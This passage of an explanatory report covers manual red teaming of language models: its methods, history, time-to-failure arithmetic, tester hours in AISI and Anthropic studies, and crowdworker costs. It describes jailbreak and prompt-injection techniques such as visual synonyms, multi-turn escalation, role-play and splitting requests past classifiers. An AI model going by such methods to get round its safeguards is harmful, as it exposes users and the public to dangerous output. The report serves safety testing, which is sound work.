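# Manual Red Teaming of Language Models: Why It Is Slow and Scales Poorly Across Applications

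## What manual red teaming is and how an exercise is run

Manual red teaming is a form of adversarial testing in which people try to make a language model, or a product built on one, misbehave. The testers write their own attacks, read the responses and adapt. Developers use it to find failures, such as abusive or dangerous answers, leaks of private data and unauthorised actions, before users or real attackers do. In automated red teaming, a program or another model writes the attacks instead. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) also describes a mixed approach, in which people write a first set of prompts and a model then produces many more like them.

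The term "red teaming" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop simulation that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. American simulations kept the colour during the Cold War, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using "red teams" to probe the security of classified computer systems. The term now has a fairly settled meaning in computer security, but *How to improve AI red teaming*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls it "fuzzier" in AI. Practitioners also define it differently. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at outsourcing firms described simulated attacks that look for technical risks, while a risk manager described testing in advance to prevent a product from producing harmful content.

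A safety benchmark is a fixed list of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so anyone can run two models through it and compare the results. A red teamer instead chooses each message based on the model's last reply. This uncovers failures that nobody had thought to write down, but it also means that no two exercises consist of the same attempts. The two methods can also give different results for the same safeguard. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) found in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* that a prompt with examples of harmless conversation did not make a model significantly harder to attack, although their own earlier static tests had shown a benefit. According to Ahmad and colleagues, human testing is useful mainly where no reliable benchmark exists yet and nobody has enough experience of a new system to know what a good benchmark would measure.

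Conventional penetration testing checks whether an attacker can break into a computer system. The faults it finds tend to be isolated mistakes, such as code that fails to check its input, and a small change to the code often repairs them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) explains why AI systems are harder to test and repair. They can cause psychological and social harm as well as losses to an organisation. Failures appear where designers did not expect them, inspecting the inside of a model seldom reveals the cause, and many well-known weaknesses have no known fix. Testers therefore have to attack a language model again after a repair to check that it worked.

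Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is one of degree, since processors have suffered for years from Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities with no general remedy. They want to merge AI red teaming with security red teaming. Their opponents think that AI is fundamentally different from other software and that borrowed procedures would impose the wrong structure on a young field. For now the two communities hardly overlap. In a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on security red teaming, no security team reported an attack on an AI component, and no AI team reported the scanning and vulnerability analysis that are routine for security teams.

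### Models, applications and attacks

A model is the trained algorithm. An application wraps it in instructions, data, tools, filters and an interface, and the tester of an application wants to know what the whole product will do for its particular users. For example, a library assistant might be able to search the catalogue and renew loans. Even if its model declines every abusive request, the assistant may still renew books on a stranger's account because of how the developer connected it to the loan system. A filter can also catch what a weak model lets through. Sinha and colleagues point out that individually safe components can combine into a vulnerable system, and that proper controls can make a system secure even when its parts are not. A clean result for the model is therefore weak evidence about the safety of the application. Majumdar and colleagues criticize current practice for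 still concentrating on models.

Two common kinds of attack are jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse. For example, a developer might train a model never to write the word "hibiscus", as a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. If the model refuses a direct request for the word but uses it when asked for a poem about tropical gardens, the poem request is a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a whole class of forbidden requests.

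A prompt injection is an instruction that makes an application act against the wishes of its developer or user. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the inbox, and one message contains a line telling the assistant to write its summary as a limerick. If the assistant writes a limerick, the injection has worked. This is an indirect injection, because the instruction was in material the application read rather than in anything the user typed. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) mentions outside sources such as Wikipedia as places where an attacker could plant such instructions.

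The usual measure of all this is the attack success rate. Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Against The Achilles' Heel*, give the standard formula:

ASR = Σ I(Qᵢ) / |D|

Here D is the set of adversarial queries, |D| is their number, and I(Qᵢ) equals 1 if the model complied with query Qᵢ and 0 if it did not. If 20 attempts at the hibiscus model produce the word three times, the rate is 15 percent. Another team might count scenarios instead of attempts, allow ten tries at each, and record a success if any try works. With the same 15 percent chance on every independent try, its rate would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 percent, even though the model is no weaker.

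Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published comparisons often rest on mismatches of this kind. Their hibiscus example also shows that a criterion of failure, such as "the response contains the word hibiscus", can be precise and have nothing to do with safety. A rate is therefore only as meaningful as the rule behind I, and that rule varies between studies. Some search the reply for stock phrases such as an apology, according to Lin and colleagues, while others have a second language model judge it.

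### The steps of an exercise

An exercise begins with a decision about which harms to look for. At OpenAI, staff make the first choice through threat modelling, which means listing and ranking what could go wrong. According to Ahmad and colleagues, they consider where they expect the new model to be more capable, where earlier models broke the content rules, and how people are likely to use the system. Each area of testing should ideally come with a question of the form "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Ahmad and colleagues list more than a dozen example areas, including medicine, law, elections, privacy, self-harm and chemical weapons. No product gets equal attention in all of them. For GPT-4, OpenAI put the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour first, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 it gave more weight to misleading pictures and biased representation.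 CSET's *Revisiting AI red teaming* notes that an automation tool cannot make this choice for its users.

The harms on the list determine whom the organisers have to recruit. OpenAI considers profession, education, age, gender, region and languages. Insiders are useful early on because they know the system, and they are also useful when trade secrets or legal constraints keep outsiders away. Outsiders bring independence and knowledge that the developer lacks. For example, scientists examined how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. Members of the public can also take part without training in attack methods, and *Reality Check* (2025) credits them with finding failures across cultures and languages that experts may not anticipate.

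The organisers must then choose which version of the model to test, and each has drawbacks. An early version without safeguards shows the model's underlying capabilities, but it is harder to use, may need separate engineering to run, and does not behave like the eventual product. A later version with refusals and filters lets testers attack those defences, though it may still lack the monitoring and enforcement that surround a live service. Only the released product has everything in place, and by then the public has it too. Time spent testing an early version can be lost because, as Ahmad and colleagues admit, the next version may make the findings obsolete.

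Testers also receive instructions, which may describe the model, its known limits, its existing safeguards and the areas that matter most. OpenAI keeps these instructions open-ended for exploratory exercises but specifies the domains, threat models and format of the findings for structured ones. The interface also affects what testers can do and see. An API lets them send many prompts quickly, the ordinary product shows them what a user would see, and a purpose-built platform can show several replies side by side.

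A red teaming exercise takes a good deal of administration before anyone types an attack. Since its March 2025 revision, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024) has included a worked exercise on an application that answers questions from retrieved documents. The guide's explanatory annex starts with a preparation phase, which covers forming the team, finding a budget, contracting outside firms, building a test environment, and confirming who testers should escalate problems to.

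An attack may take a single message or a long conversation. Some attacks reveal ways around a known defence. Testers of the DALL-E systems found that "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones, got past the safeguards against sexual images. Other attacks reveal unexpected problems that no rule covered, such as GPT-4o, a model that can speak, answering testers in an unintended imitation of their own voices.

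OpenAI's testers record the prompt and the reply, or the entire conversation, for every finding. They usually add a category, a level of risk and the reasoning behind that level. Company staff then decide whether an existing policy covers the example and whether the example violates it. If no policy applies, they must write one or change what they want the model to do. Ahmad and colleagues call this sorting "a key challenge", and somebody has to read the material before it can start. CSET reports that judges at one public exercise worked a whole weekend to evaluate every submission by hand.

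The developer then fixes the problems that the exercise found. OpenAI, for example, reinforced the DALL-E safeguards against visual synonyms before it deployed the system. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming "performative" unless the organisation tracks each issue, ranks it by risk, fixes it and verifies that the fix has created no new problem.

OpenAI tries to reduce the work of verification by turning findings into repeatable tests. For DALL-E 3, its staff had GPT-4 generate more prompts from the ones testers had written, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the language model writing prompts for the image generator refused forbidden requests or rewrote them sufficiently. Such tests can catch known failures that return, but they are less useful for finding new ones.

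### From chatbot research to release procedure

Most of this sequence is older than ChatGPT. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) built a classifier for offensive language and asked crowdworkers to "beat the system" by writing messages that they considered offensive but the classifier labeled safe. The researchers retrained the classifier on the successful attacks and had workers attack it again, over three rounds of 1,000 messages each. The attacks grew subtler, with profanity appearing in 18.2 percent of the offensive messages that workers wrote with no classifier to beat, but in only 1.2 percent of those from the third round. The workers' average scores also fell from round to round, an early sign that failures become harder to find as the target is better defended.

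Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, then had the crowdworkers attack the chatbot itself. They collected 5,784 conversations. In each, a worker tried over 14 turns to provoke the bot into an unsafe reply and marked each reply as safe or unsafe. Three other people then verified the labels. The team published the method the next year as *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (2021). In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used the format on a larger scale, with 324 crowdworkers and 38,961 attacks.

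Meanwhile, AI laboratories were making red teaming part of their product releases. OpenAI brought in outside experts to test DALL-E 2 in early 2022 and has since described external red teaming in its published safety documents for models including GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI describes its earliest efforts as "primarily manual" in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). In July 2023, it joined other leading laboratories in committing to invest further in red teaming, and later that year a US executive order defined AI red teaming in federal policy.

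### Two separate costs

Ahmad and colleagues call their form of red teaming "resource intensive" in both time and money, and warn that organisations with fewer resources may be unable to use it at scale. They don't quantify either. The total depends on how many exercises an organisation needs and on the time and money each one takes: the preparation, the hours testers spend before they find a failure, the experts' fees, and the reading and judging afterwards.

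The number of exercises a company needs depends on coverage, the share of relevant combinations of application, harm, language, user and attack type that someone has tested. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a comprehensive view of the entire "harm surface" as the primary objective of existing practice. A company with five applications, ten harms, four languages, three groups of users and six types of attack has 3,600 combinations, and a sixth application adds 720 more. One exercise can cover many combinations, and many aren't worth testing, but a new version of the underlying model makes every earlier result somewhat less certain. Faster testers and cheaper judging make each exercise less expensive but don't reduce the number of combinations. To need fewer exercises, the company must either show that a result from one application, language or version holds for another,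 or decide which combinations to leave untested.

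## How long people take to find a failure

Papers on red teaming, including one by Ahmad and colleagues, often call manual testing slow or costly without timing it. When a paper does give a duration, it may only be the length of the exercise. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, found exercises lasting from thirty minutes to two weeks. An exercise's time limit shows how long the organisers could keep their testers, and finding a failure may take much more or much less time than that.

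The most useful measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models and has timed its own experts, and from Anthropic, which has estimated the hours that outside testers spent attacking its safeguards. Most of these figures are for universal jailbreaks that extract dangerous scientific knowledge. Some developers defend this area more heavily than almost any other, so the same testers would probably need far less time to get an embarrassing answer out of an ordinary product.

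### The tester's loop

A tester forms an idea about how the target might fail, writes a message, reads the reply and revises the idea. Reading the reply can take longer than writing the message. A refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter, and the tester has to guess which. An answer that looks like a success may be wrong, or too vague to matter.

An attack that gets past a filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 a set of very hard science questions, and it answered 74.2 percent correctly. When they put the same questions through two attacks that split up the request and disguised the reply, accuracy fell to 32.3 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. A tester who finds such a method may therefore have to keep revising it until the answers are good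 enough to count.

Many attacks also need a whole conversation. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), some of the recruited testers began with harmless questions and escalated over several turns, and others set up role-playing scenarios. If writing a message and reading the reply takes one minute, a conversation of 14 turns, the length that Xu and colleagues used in 2020, takes 14 minutes. The tester may learn only at the end that the approach was hopeless from the third turn.

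Each attempt takes even longer when testing agents, which use tools and take actions. To find out whether a library assistant will renew books on a stranger's account, a tester must set up two accounts with loans, hold the conversation, wait while the assistant calls the loan system, check what changed there, and undo any changes before trying again. The tester can't rely on the assistant's written reply, which may report a renewal that never happened or omit one that did.

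To find a universal jailbreak, a tester has to repeat the loop with the same method across a list of questions. Sharma and colleagues used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than 30 of the submitted reports contained a sufficiently detailed answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one for the hardest. A tester can therefore spend much of the time on the hardest one or two questions.

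### From success rates to hours

Suppose every attempt has the same probability p of success, regardless of what happened before. The tester then needs 1/p attempts on average. An unlucky tester will need many more, so someone planning an exercise may prefer to know how many attempts give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

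n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. At five minutes per attempt, the hours are as follows:

| Success rate per attempt (p) | Average attempts needed | Average hours | Attempts for a 95% chance | Hours for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.8 | 29 | 2.4 |
| 2% | 50 | 4.2 | 149 | 12.4 |
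| 0.5% | 200 | 16.7 | 598 | 49.8 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 83.3 | 2,995 | about 250 |

Search time is inversely proportional to p, so if a developer makes attacks twenty times less likely to succeed, the search takes about twenty times longer. Search time is also proportional to the length of each attempt. With 14-minute conversations, the search in the 2 percent row would take about 35 hours instead of 12.4.

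A tester who finds no failures can use the same formula to put an upper bound on p. If n attempts have all failed, the largest p that would still produce that result at least 5 percent of the time is about 3/n. Three hundred failed attempts, or 25 hours of work, are therefore compatible with a success rate of 1 percent. Lowering that bound to 0.1 percent for one version of one target takes about 3,000 failed attempts, or 250 hours.

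### Why the arithmetic is only a rough guide

Human attempts aren't independent. The formula overstates the time for a tester who learns from each refusal, because later attempts are more likely to succeed, and understates it for one who keeps rewording the same bad idea, because later attempts add almost no chance of success.

A public challenge that Anthropic ran in February 2025 shows how uneven progress can be. Visitors tried to get a protected version of its Claude model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, and then four participants did in the last two. If four successes fell at random over seven equally busy days, the chance of all four landing in the last two would be (2/7)⁴, or less than 1 percent. Differences in how busy the days were and the cash prizes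 Anthropic announced on the third day may help explain the late successes, but participants had probably also been building on what they learned earlier in the week.

The number of attempts can be misleading too. In the most recent study by Cunningham and colleagues, testers made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or roughly one every 32 seconds. Nobody can think up a new attack, write it and study the reply that fast for weeks. The testers had API access, so many of the attempts were presumably scripted or slight variations on one another. Putting 198,000 into the 3/n formula would give too low a number, because most of the attempts didn't provide new evidence.

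Counting testers instead of attempts is more cautious. In the 2025 study by Sharma and colleagues, none of 183 active testers found a universal jailbreak. If each tester counts as one independent trial, the 3/n formula gives an upper bound of 1.6 percent on the chance that a similar person would succeed in a similar amount of time. In the public challenge, which used a later version of the safeguard, one of 339 participants (0.3 percent) found a universal jailbreak. This rate is well within the bound, so the earlier result of zero was not good evidence that no such jailbreak existed.

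The bound also doesn't cover attacks that nobody tried, including kinds that nobody has thought of yet. Three thousand failed attempts in English don't limit the success rate in Welsh. In later work at Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues went back to the 2025 design, which used one classifier to check what users typed and another to check what the model wrote. They identified two families of attacks that exploited the separation between the classifiers, and testers found four universal jailbreaks against their version of the design. That version was far less strict than the 2025 prototype, so the comparison isn't exact, but thousands of hours of earlier testing had not ruled out weaknesses in the design.

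### Expert time against stronger safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives the clearest evidence that safeguards lengthen the search. AISI's experts attacked two leading systems released six months apart, and in each they found a universal jailbreak that extracted answers about biological misuse. The first system took 10 minutes because a publicly known attack worked on it. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much expert effort, and required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

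Each of the two systems was measured only once, and the 10 minutes reflect both the system's weakness and the fact that the attack had already been published. Still, the testers came from one institute and were looking for the same kind of failure, so the difference is more informative than a comparison between, say, crowdworkers in one study and chemists in another.

The improvement is also narrow. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) reported that finding a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Users of open-weight models can easily remove trained refusals and switch off any filter. Among recent closed systems, AISI found that some could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others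 took specialists many hours. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to attack. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition, and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit). It attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much effort each developer put into its defences. A company that moves its product to a newer model therefore can't assume attackers will need longer to find a failure.

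In 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over several steps. OpenAI has since reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its newer GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a tester's attempts resembled those requests and every answer that wasn't a refusal counted as a success, the tester would need an average of about 12 attempts to find a failure in Astra, compared with 2.4 in Sol. At five minutes each, 12 attempts would still take only an hour. The real time could be much shorter or much longer, because people adapt their attempts while a fixed test set doesn't, and the released product has filters in addition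 to the model's own refusals.

### Tester hours in Anthropic's studies

Anthropic's figures come from larger groups and include the hours of people who found nothing. In the first study, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype over two months. They counted people as active if they made at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked at least three of them. The 183 active testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours, or about 26 hours each.

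That estimate is quite uncertain, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into fixed-length time slots, counted the slots in which each tester had been active, and adjusted the totals using the hours testers reported in a survey. They warn that the total may be too high because it depends on self-reports, even though they paid for each survey response regardless of the hours claimed.

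The testers submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One seemed to, but a software error had let through up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier flagged the reply. The prototype was too strict to release because it would have refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The hours therefore show how long people can search without success against a safeguard that also blocks much harmless conversation.

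The public challenge in February 2025 used a version that refused far fewer harmless requests. Its 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours, or roughly 11 hours each, on more than 300,000 chat interactions. One found a universal jailbreak and another found a borderline case. Anthropic points out two ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of responding to successful attacks.

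In the 2026 study, Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They defined a high-risk failure as an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model gave. Testers reported their own discovery times.

| System | Attempts | High-risk failures | Reported discovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 27 hours (average for four universal jailbreaks) |
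| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 100 hours (the only universal jailbreak) |
| Two-stage version, with a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 33 hours (average for high-risk failures) |
| Final production system | 198,000 | 1 | 30 hours (the only high-risk failure) |

The times in the last column aren't evidence of a trend in difficulty, because the first two are for universal jailbreaks and the last two are for the broader category of high-risk failures. From the third system on, Anthropic also gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria, raised the top reward and replaced four of the eight questions. These changes were meant to make testing more efficient, and some could have shortened the search regardless of how strong the safeguard was.

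Cunningham and colleagues prefer to compare failures per thousand attempts, which fell from 0.019 for the first system to 0.005 for the last. A decline is plausible, but the last figure is based on a single failure. At the first system's rate, the 198,000 attempts on the last system would have produced 3.7 failures on average. If the attempts were independent, the chance of seeing one failure or none would still have been about 12 percent.

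The one successful tester reported spending 30 hours, while all the testers together spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. A developer can't know in advance who will succeed, so it has to plan for the whole search. Published discovery times also leave out everybody who gave up, which makes failures look quicker to find than they are.

Even the total hours depend on who takes part. No one in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Some testers in the 2025 study also used other language models to develop their attacks. The recorded hours therefore include some machine-assisted work, and purely manual work might have taken longer.

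Developers' safety documents for 2026 models also describe effort in other units. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions targeted red teaming for cybersecurity and biology and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, but the number of partners can't be converted into hours of testing. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, but this figure measures computing time, not how long people worked.

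### When a slow search is good news

A search can take a long time because the testers are inexperienced, the interface is clumsy or the definition of failure is strict. It can also take a long time because the target is hard to break, which is what the developer wants. One of the two tests in AISI's comparison took only 10 minutes, far less than the other, because the safeguard was poor. A developer that judged its red team by failures per hour would rate the team more highly for testing weaker products.

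For the same reason, each further gain in assurance takes more testing. Testers find the easy failures first, and each repair lowers p, so the next failure takes longer to find. Eventually the team has to stop after a period without finding any, and by the 3/n formula, a short period establishes little.

An attack can also take much longer to find than to use. Once someone publishes a jailbreak that took seven hours to find, the next person may be able to copy it in minutes, as AISI's experts did with the known attack on the first system they tested. A long discovery time protects users only while the method stays secret. After that, protection depends on the developer blocking it.

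### The time testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources for safety testing. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says GPT-4 was tested for six months and the newer o3 model for days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says the testing period is sometimes less than a week, and cites a current tester who argues that more powerful models call for more caution.

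OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Former staff had also criticised the company for testing "checkpoints", or intermediate versions of a model, and OpenAI said these were nearly identical to the final versions. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The evidence for the shorter schedule comes mostly from unnamed sources, but one outside evaluator made a related complaint publicly. METR, which measures what AI models can do, said it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and expected that more effort would have revealed better performance, according to *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, Briefly's digest of a TechCrunch article. METR was measuring capabilities rather than trying to break safeguards, but a short deadline limits both. The six months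 for GPT-4 can't be converted directly into tester hours either, because they are calendar time and cover all safety testing.

One person who works a 40-hour week and spends five minutes on each attempt can make 480 attempts. If all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent. Ten people could make 4,800 attempts in the same week and lower that limit to 0.06 percent, provided that they tried different things. More staff can therefore make up for a short deadline when the work is easy to divide.

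The work is harder to divide when one person has to develop a single difficult attack. An expert could fit AISI's six-hour or seven-hour jailbreak into a week, and perhaps the 30-hour failure in Anthropic's final system. The 100-hour jailbreak would take two and a half weeks of full-time work. Hiring more testers raises the chance that one of them has the right idea early, but they can't split the learning between them.

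The week also has to include repairs and another round of attacks. After AISI reported the GPT-5.5 jailbreak it had found in six hours, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

Some testing is no longer tied to a launch date. In May 2025 AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, as part of a continuing collaboration that covered ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI said its safeguard testing for GPT-5.6 was more intensive than for any earlier release and would continue during deployment. This gives testers time for searches that take longer than a week, but users, including malicious ones, have access to the product in the meantime.

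In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen and red-team its research environments and extend its monitoring. That work concerned the risks of training and testing models inside the company, so it did not directly give testers more time with a finished product.

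## Who does the testing and what it costs

The cost of manual red teaming depends heavily on who does it. Crowdworkers are cheap and plentiful, but they may not recognise a dangerous answer about chemistry. Chemists would, but they charge more and have other work to do.

The best-documented case is still the 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues, who published their workers' pay, speed and output along with the attacks themselves. The study predates ChatGPT and its largest model had 52 billion parameters, so its success rates can't be applied to current products, but its staffing problems are much less dated.

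### A crowd of 324 people

Ganguli and colleagues recruited 307 workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through Upwork, a site for freelancers. Each worker wrote a short description of a planned attack and then tried to make an AI assistant behave badly, usually over one to four turns. At every turn the interface showed two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. The second reply gave the worker twice as many chances to catch a failure and gave the researchers pairs of better and worse replies to train on. At the end, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

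The workers didn't know which of 12 models they were attacking (three sizes, each with four levels of protection). Nearly half of the attempts (17,739 of 38,961) went to a single model, because the researchers used its replies to train the scoring system behind their stronger safeguards. Much of the work therefore produced training data as well as test results.

Workers on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour. Counting each conversation as one attempt, the costs come to:

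| | At $7.50 per set | At $9.50 per set |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per attempt | $1.50 | $1.90 |
| Pay per hour, at ten attempts an hour | $15 | $19 |
| Pay for all 38,961 attempts | about $58,000 | about $74,000 |

At that speed, the whole dataset took about 3,900 hours to produce, or less if people worked faster. The totals are approximate because the Upwork freelancers earned a different rate, $20 an hour, but they are consistent with the researchers' estimate that the crowdworkers cost at least $60,000.

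Workers judged about 35 percent of their attempts successful, so each success cost roughly $4.30 to $5.40 in pay. Other people who read the conversations often disagreed with the workers' ratings. At the same wages, each success against a target that fails in only 0.5 percent of attempts would cost between $300 and $380.

Wages were also a small part of the total cost. According to Ganguli and colleagues, full-time engineering and the cost of training and running the models raised the total by at least a factor of ten. The total was therefore at least $600,000, or $15 per attempt, and halving the workers' pay would have saved at most 5 percent. A company that rents a finished model doesn't have to train one, so its costs would be divided differently, but it still has to pay someone to build the interface, answer the testers' questions and check their submissions.

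### A few people did most of the work

About 50 of the 324 workers made around 80 percent of the attempts. They averaged roughly 620 each, or 62 hours of work at ten attempts an hour, while everyone else averaged fewer than 30. If ten of the busiest 50 had dropped out, the researchers would have lost about 16 percent of their data.

Workers also varied widely in how well they could get harmful replies. Ganguli and colleagues estimated each worker's ability with a statistical method that adjusted for the model being attacked and for how harmful the planned attack was. An organiser who signs up 300 people may therefore get a few dozen productive attackers, not all of them effective, and has no obvious way to identify them beforehand.

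Paying by the set also encouraged some workers to save effort by reusing one template. They asked for an insult about a particular target that started with a particular letter, then repeated the request, changing only the target and the letter. Every variation counted as a new attempt, although it revealed almost nothing new about the model. Hourly pay removes this incentive, but the organiser then needs another way to tell whether people are working.

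The crowd's narrow makeup also made it likely to miss some problems. All of its members were based in the United States. Among the 115 who answered a demographic survey, about two thirds had at least a college degree, twice the share in the US population. Nobody in that group was under 25, so it included none of the intended users of a product such as a homework assistant for teenagers.

### What cheap labour cannot replace

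The models in the study had learned partly from Python code, but Ganguli and colleagues found no attempts to get harmful code out of them. The instructions didn't suggest it, because the researchers wanted to leave room for creativity. In informal tests, a few of their own staff had also found that a model would produce offensive material if asked to play a malevolent character, an attack that thousands of hours of crowd work had not turned up. Hiring more of the same people might not have helped, since testers can only try what occurs to them.

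Testers also need expertise to judge the model's answers. Some workers asked about explosives and illegal drugs, and the researchers could not tell whether these workers knew enough chemistry to judge the replies. If a health assistant recommends a dose of painkiller that is safe for most adults but dangerous for someone with failing kidneys, a layperson might record the answer as helpful. A nurse would be more likely to notice the error, and also more likely to mention kidneys in the question. In cybersecurity, a tester has to distinguish a working attack program from one that only looks plausible.

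Ahmad and colleagues expect this to get worse. As models become better at sophisticated subjects, people need to know more to judge how risky an answer is. Fewer people would then qualify for the work, and stronger safeguards would make each search for failures take longer.

If a specialist charges $100 an hour and spends five minutes on each attempt, an attempt costs $8.33, about five times what Ganguli's crowdworkers received. At that rate, the 250-hour search for a failure that occurs once in a thousand attempts would cost $25,000 in fees for one version of one target. This excludes the time of the company's own staff.

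Some obstacles to recruiting experts remain even when developers can pay them. Ahmad and colleagues point out that outside testers often have their own research or business interests, and that access to an unreleased model can give them an unfair advantage over competitors. A tester who discovers a new jailbreak also has information that could help a malicious user. Developers respond with strict access rules, which make it harder to recruit many testers for the subjects where a leak would do the most damage.

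### Languages and cultures

Knowledge of local languages is spread across even more people. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), argues that no single party can test models across the diverse languages in which people now use them. IMDA tried to share out the work in November and December 2024. With Humane Intelligence, an organisation that audits AI systems, it had over 350 people in nine countries test four language models for biased stereotypes, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025).

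Singapore Law Watch's *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models* describes how the models gave racially and culturally offensive answers in English and in eight Asian languages, including Hindi, Chinese and Malay. Nine languages and four models make 36 combinations. If each participant had worked on just one, each combination would have had about ten testers, all looking for the same kind of harm. The organisers also needed people to label the results, and IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* contains a separate instruction guide for these labellers.

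The 2026 round instead looked for leaks of private data from applications. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) lists over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries, or about six per country. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* reports that weaknesses were more pronounced in regional languages than in English, and that safeguards that seemed robust in English could fail when a user changed language, script or slang. Testing only in English would have made the applications seem safer than they were.

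Even together, the two rounds don't provide general coverage of the region. One covered stereotypes in models and the other covered data leaks in applications, so a hospital in Kuala Lumpur can't use either to judge whether its assistant gives safe medical advice in Malay. Testing for that would require Malay-speaking clinicians, who are harder to find than either Malay speakers or clinicians.

### Public events

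Opening a test to the public is the quickest way to get many testers. The Generative Red Team Challenge at DEF CON, a hacker conference, attracted roughly 2,500 people in 2023. This number is only a rough guide because it comes from a press release by Stormrae (2026), a company promoting a bigger event of its own.

Conference visitors test models for free, but someone still has to provide the equipment, supervise the event and judge the submissions. The testers are also limited to people who can attend and want to spend part of the conference attacking chatbots. They will probably include many security enthusiasts but few experts in fields such as oncology. They leave when the conference ends, so the developer can't ask them to check a fix a month later.

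Stormrae's own event shows that headcount can be a poor measure of testing effort. The company says 14,959 participants sent 64,526 prompts to an AI agent that controlled a pot of cryptocurrency. They averaged about four prompts each, while Ganguli's busiest workers each held some 620 conversations. Five participants succeeded and received more than $28,000 in total, or about 43 cents for every prompt submitted. Participants helped fund the prizes, because 70 percent of what they spent on credits went into the pot. The event tested only one agent, and participants attacked it only through conversation.

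### Bug bounties and the price of failure

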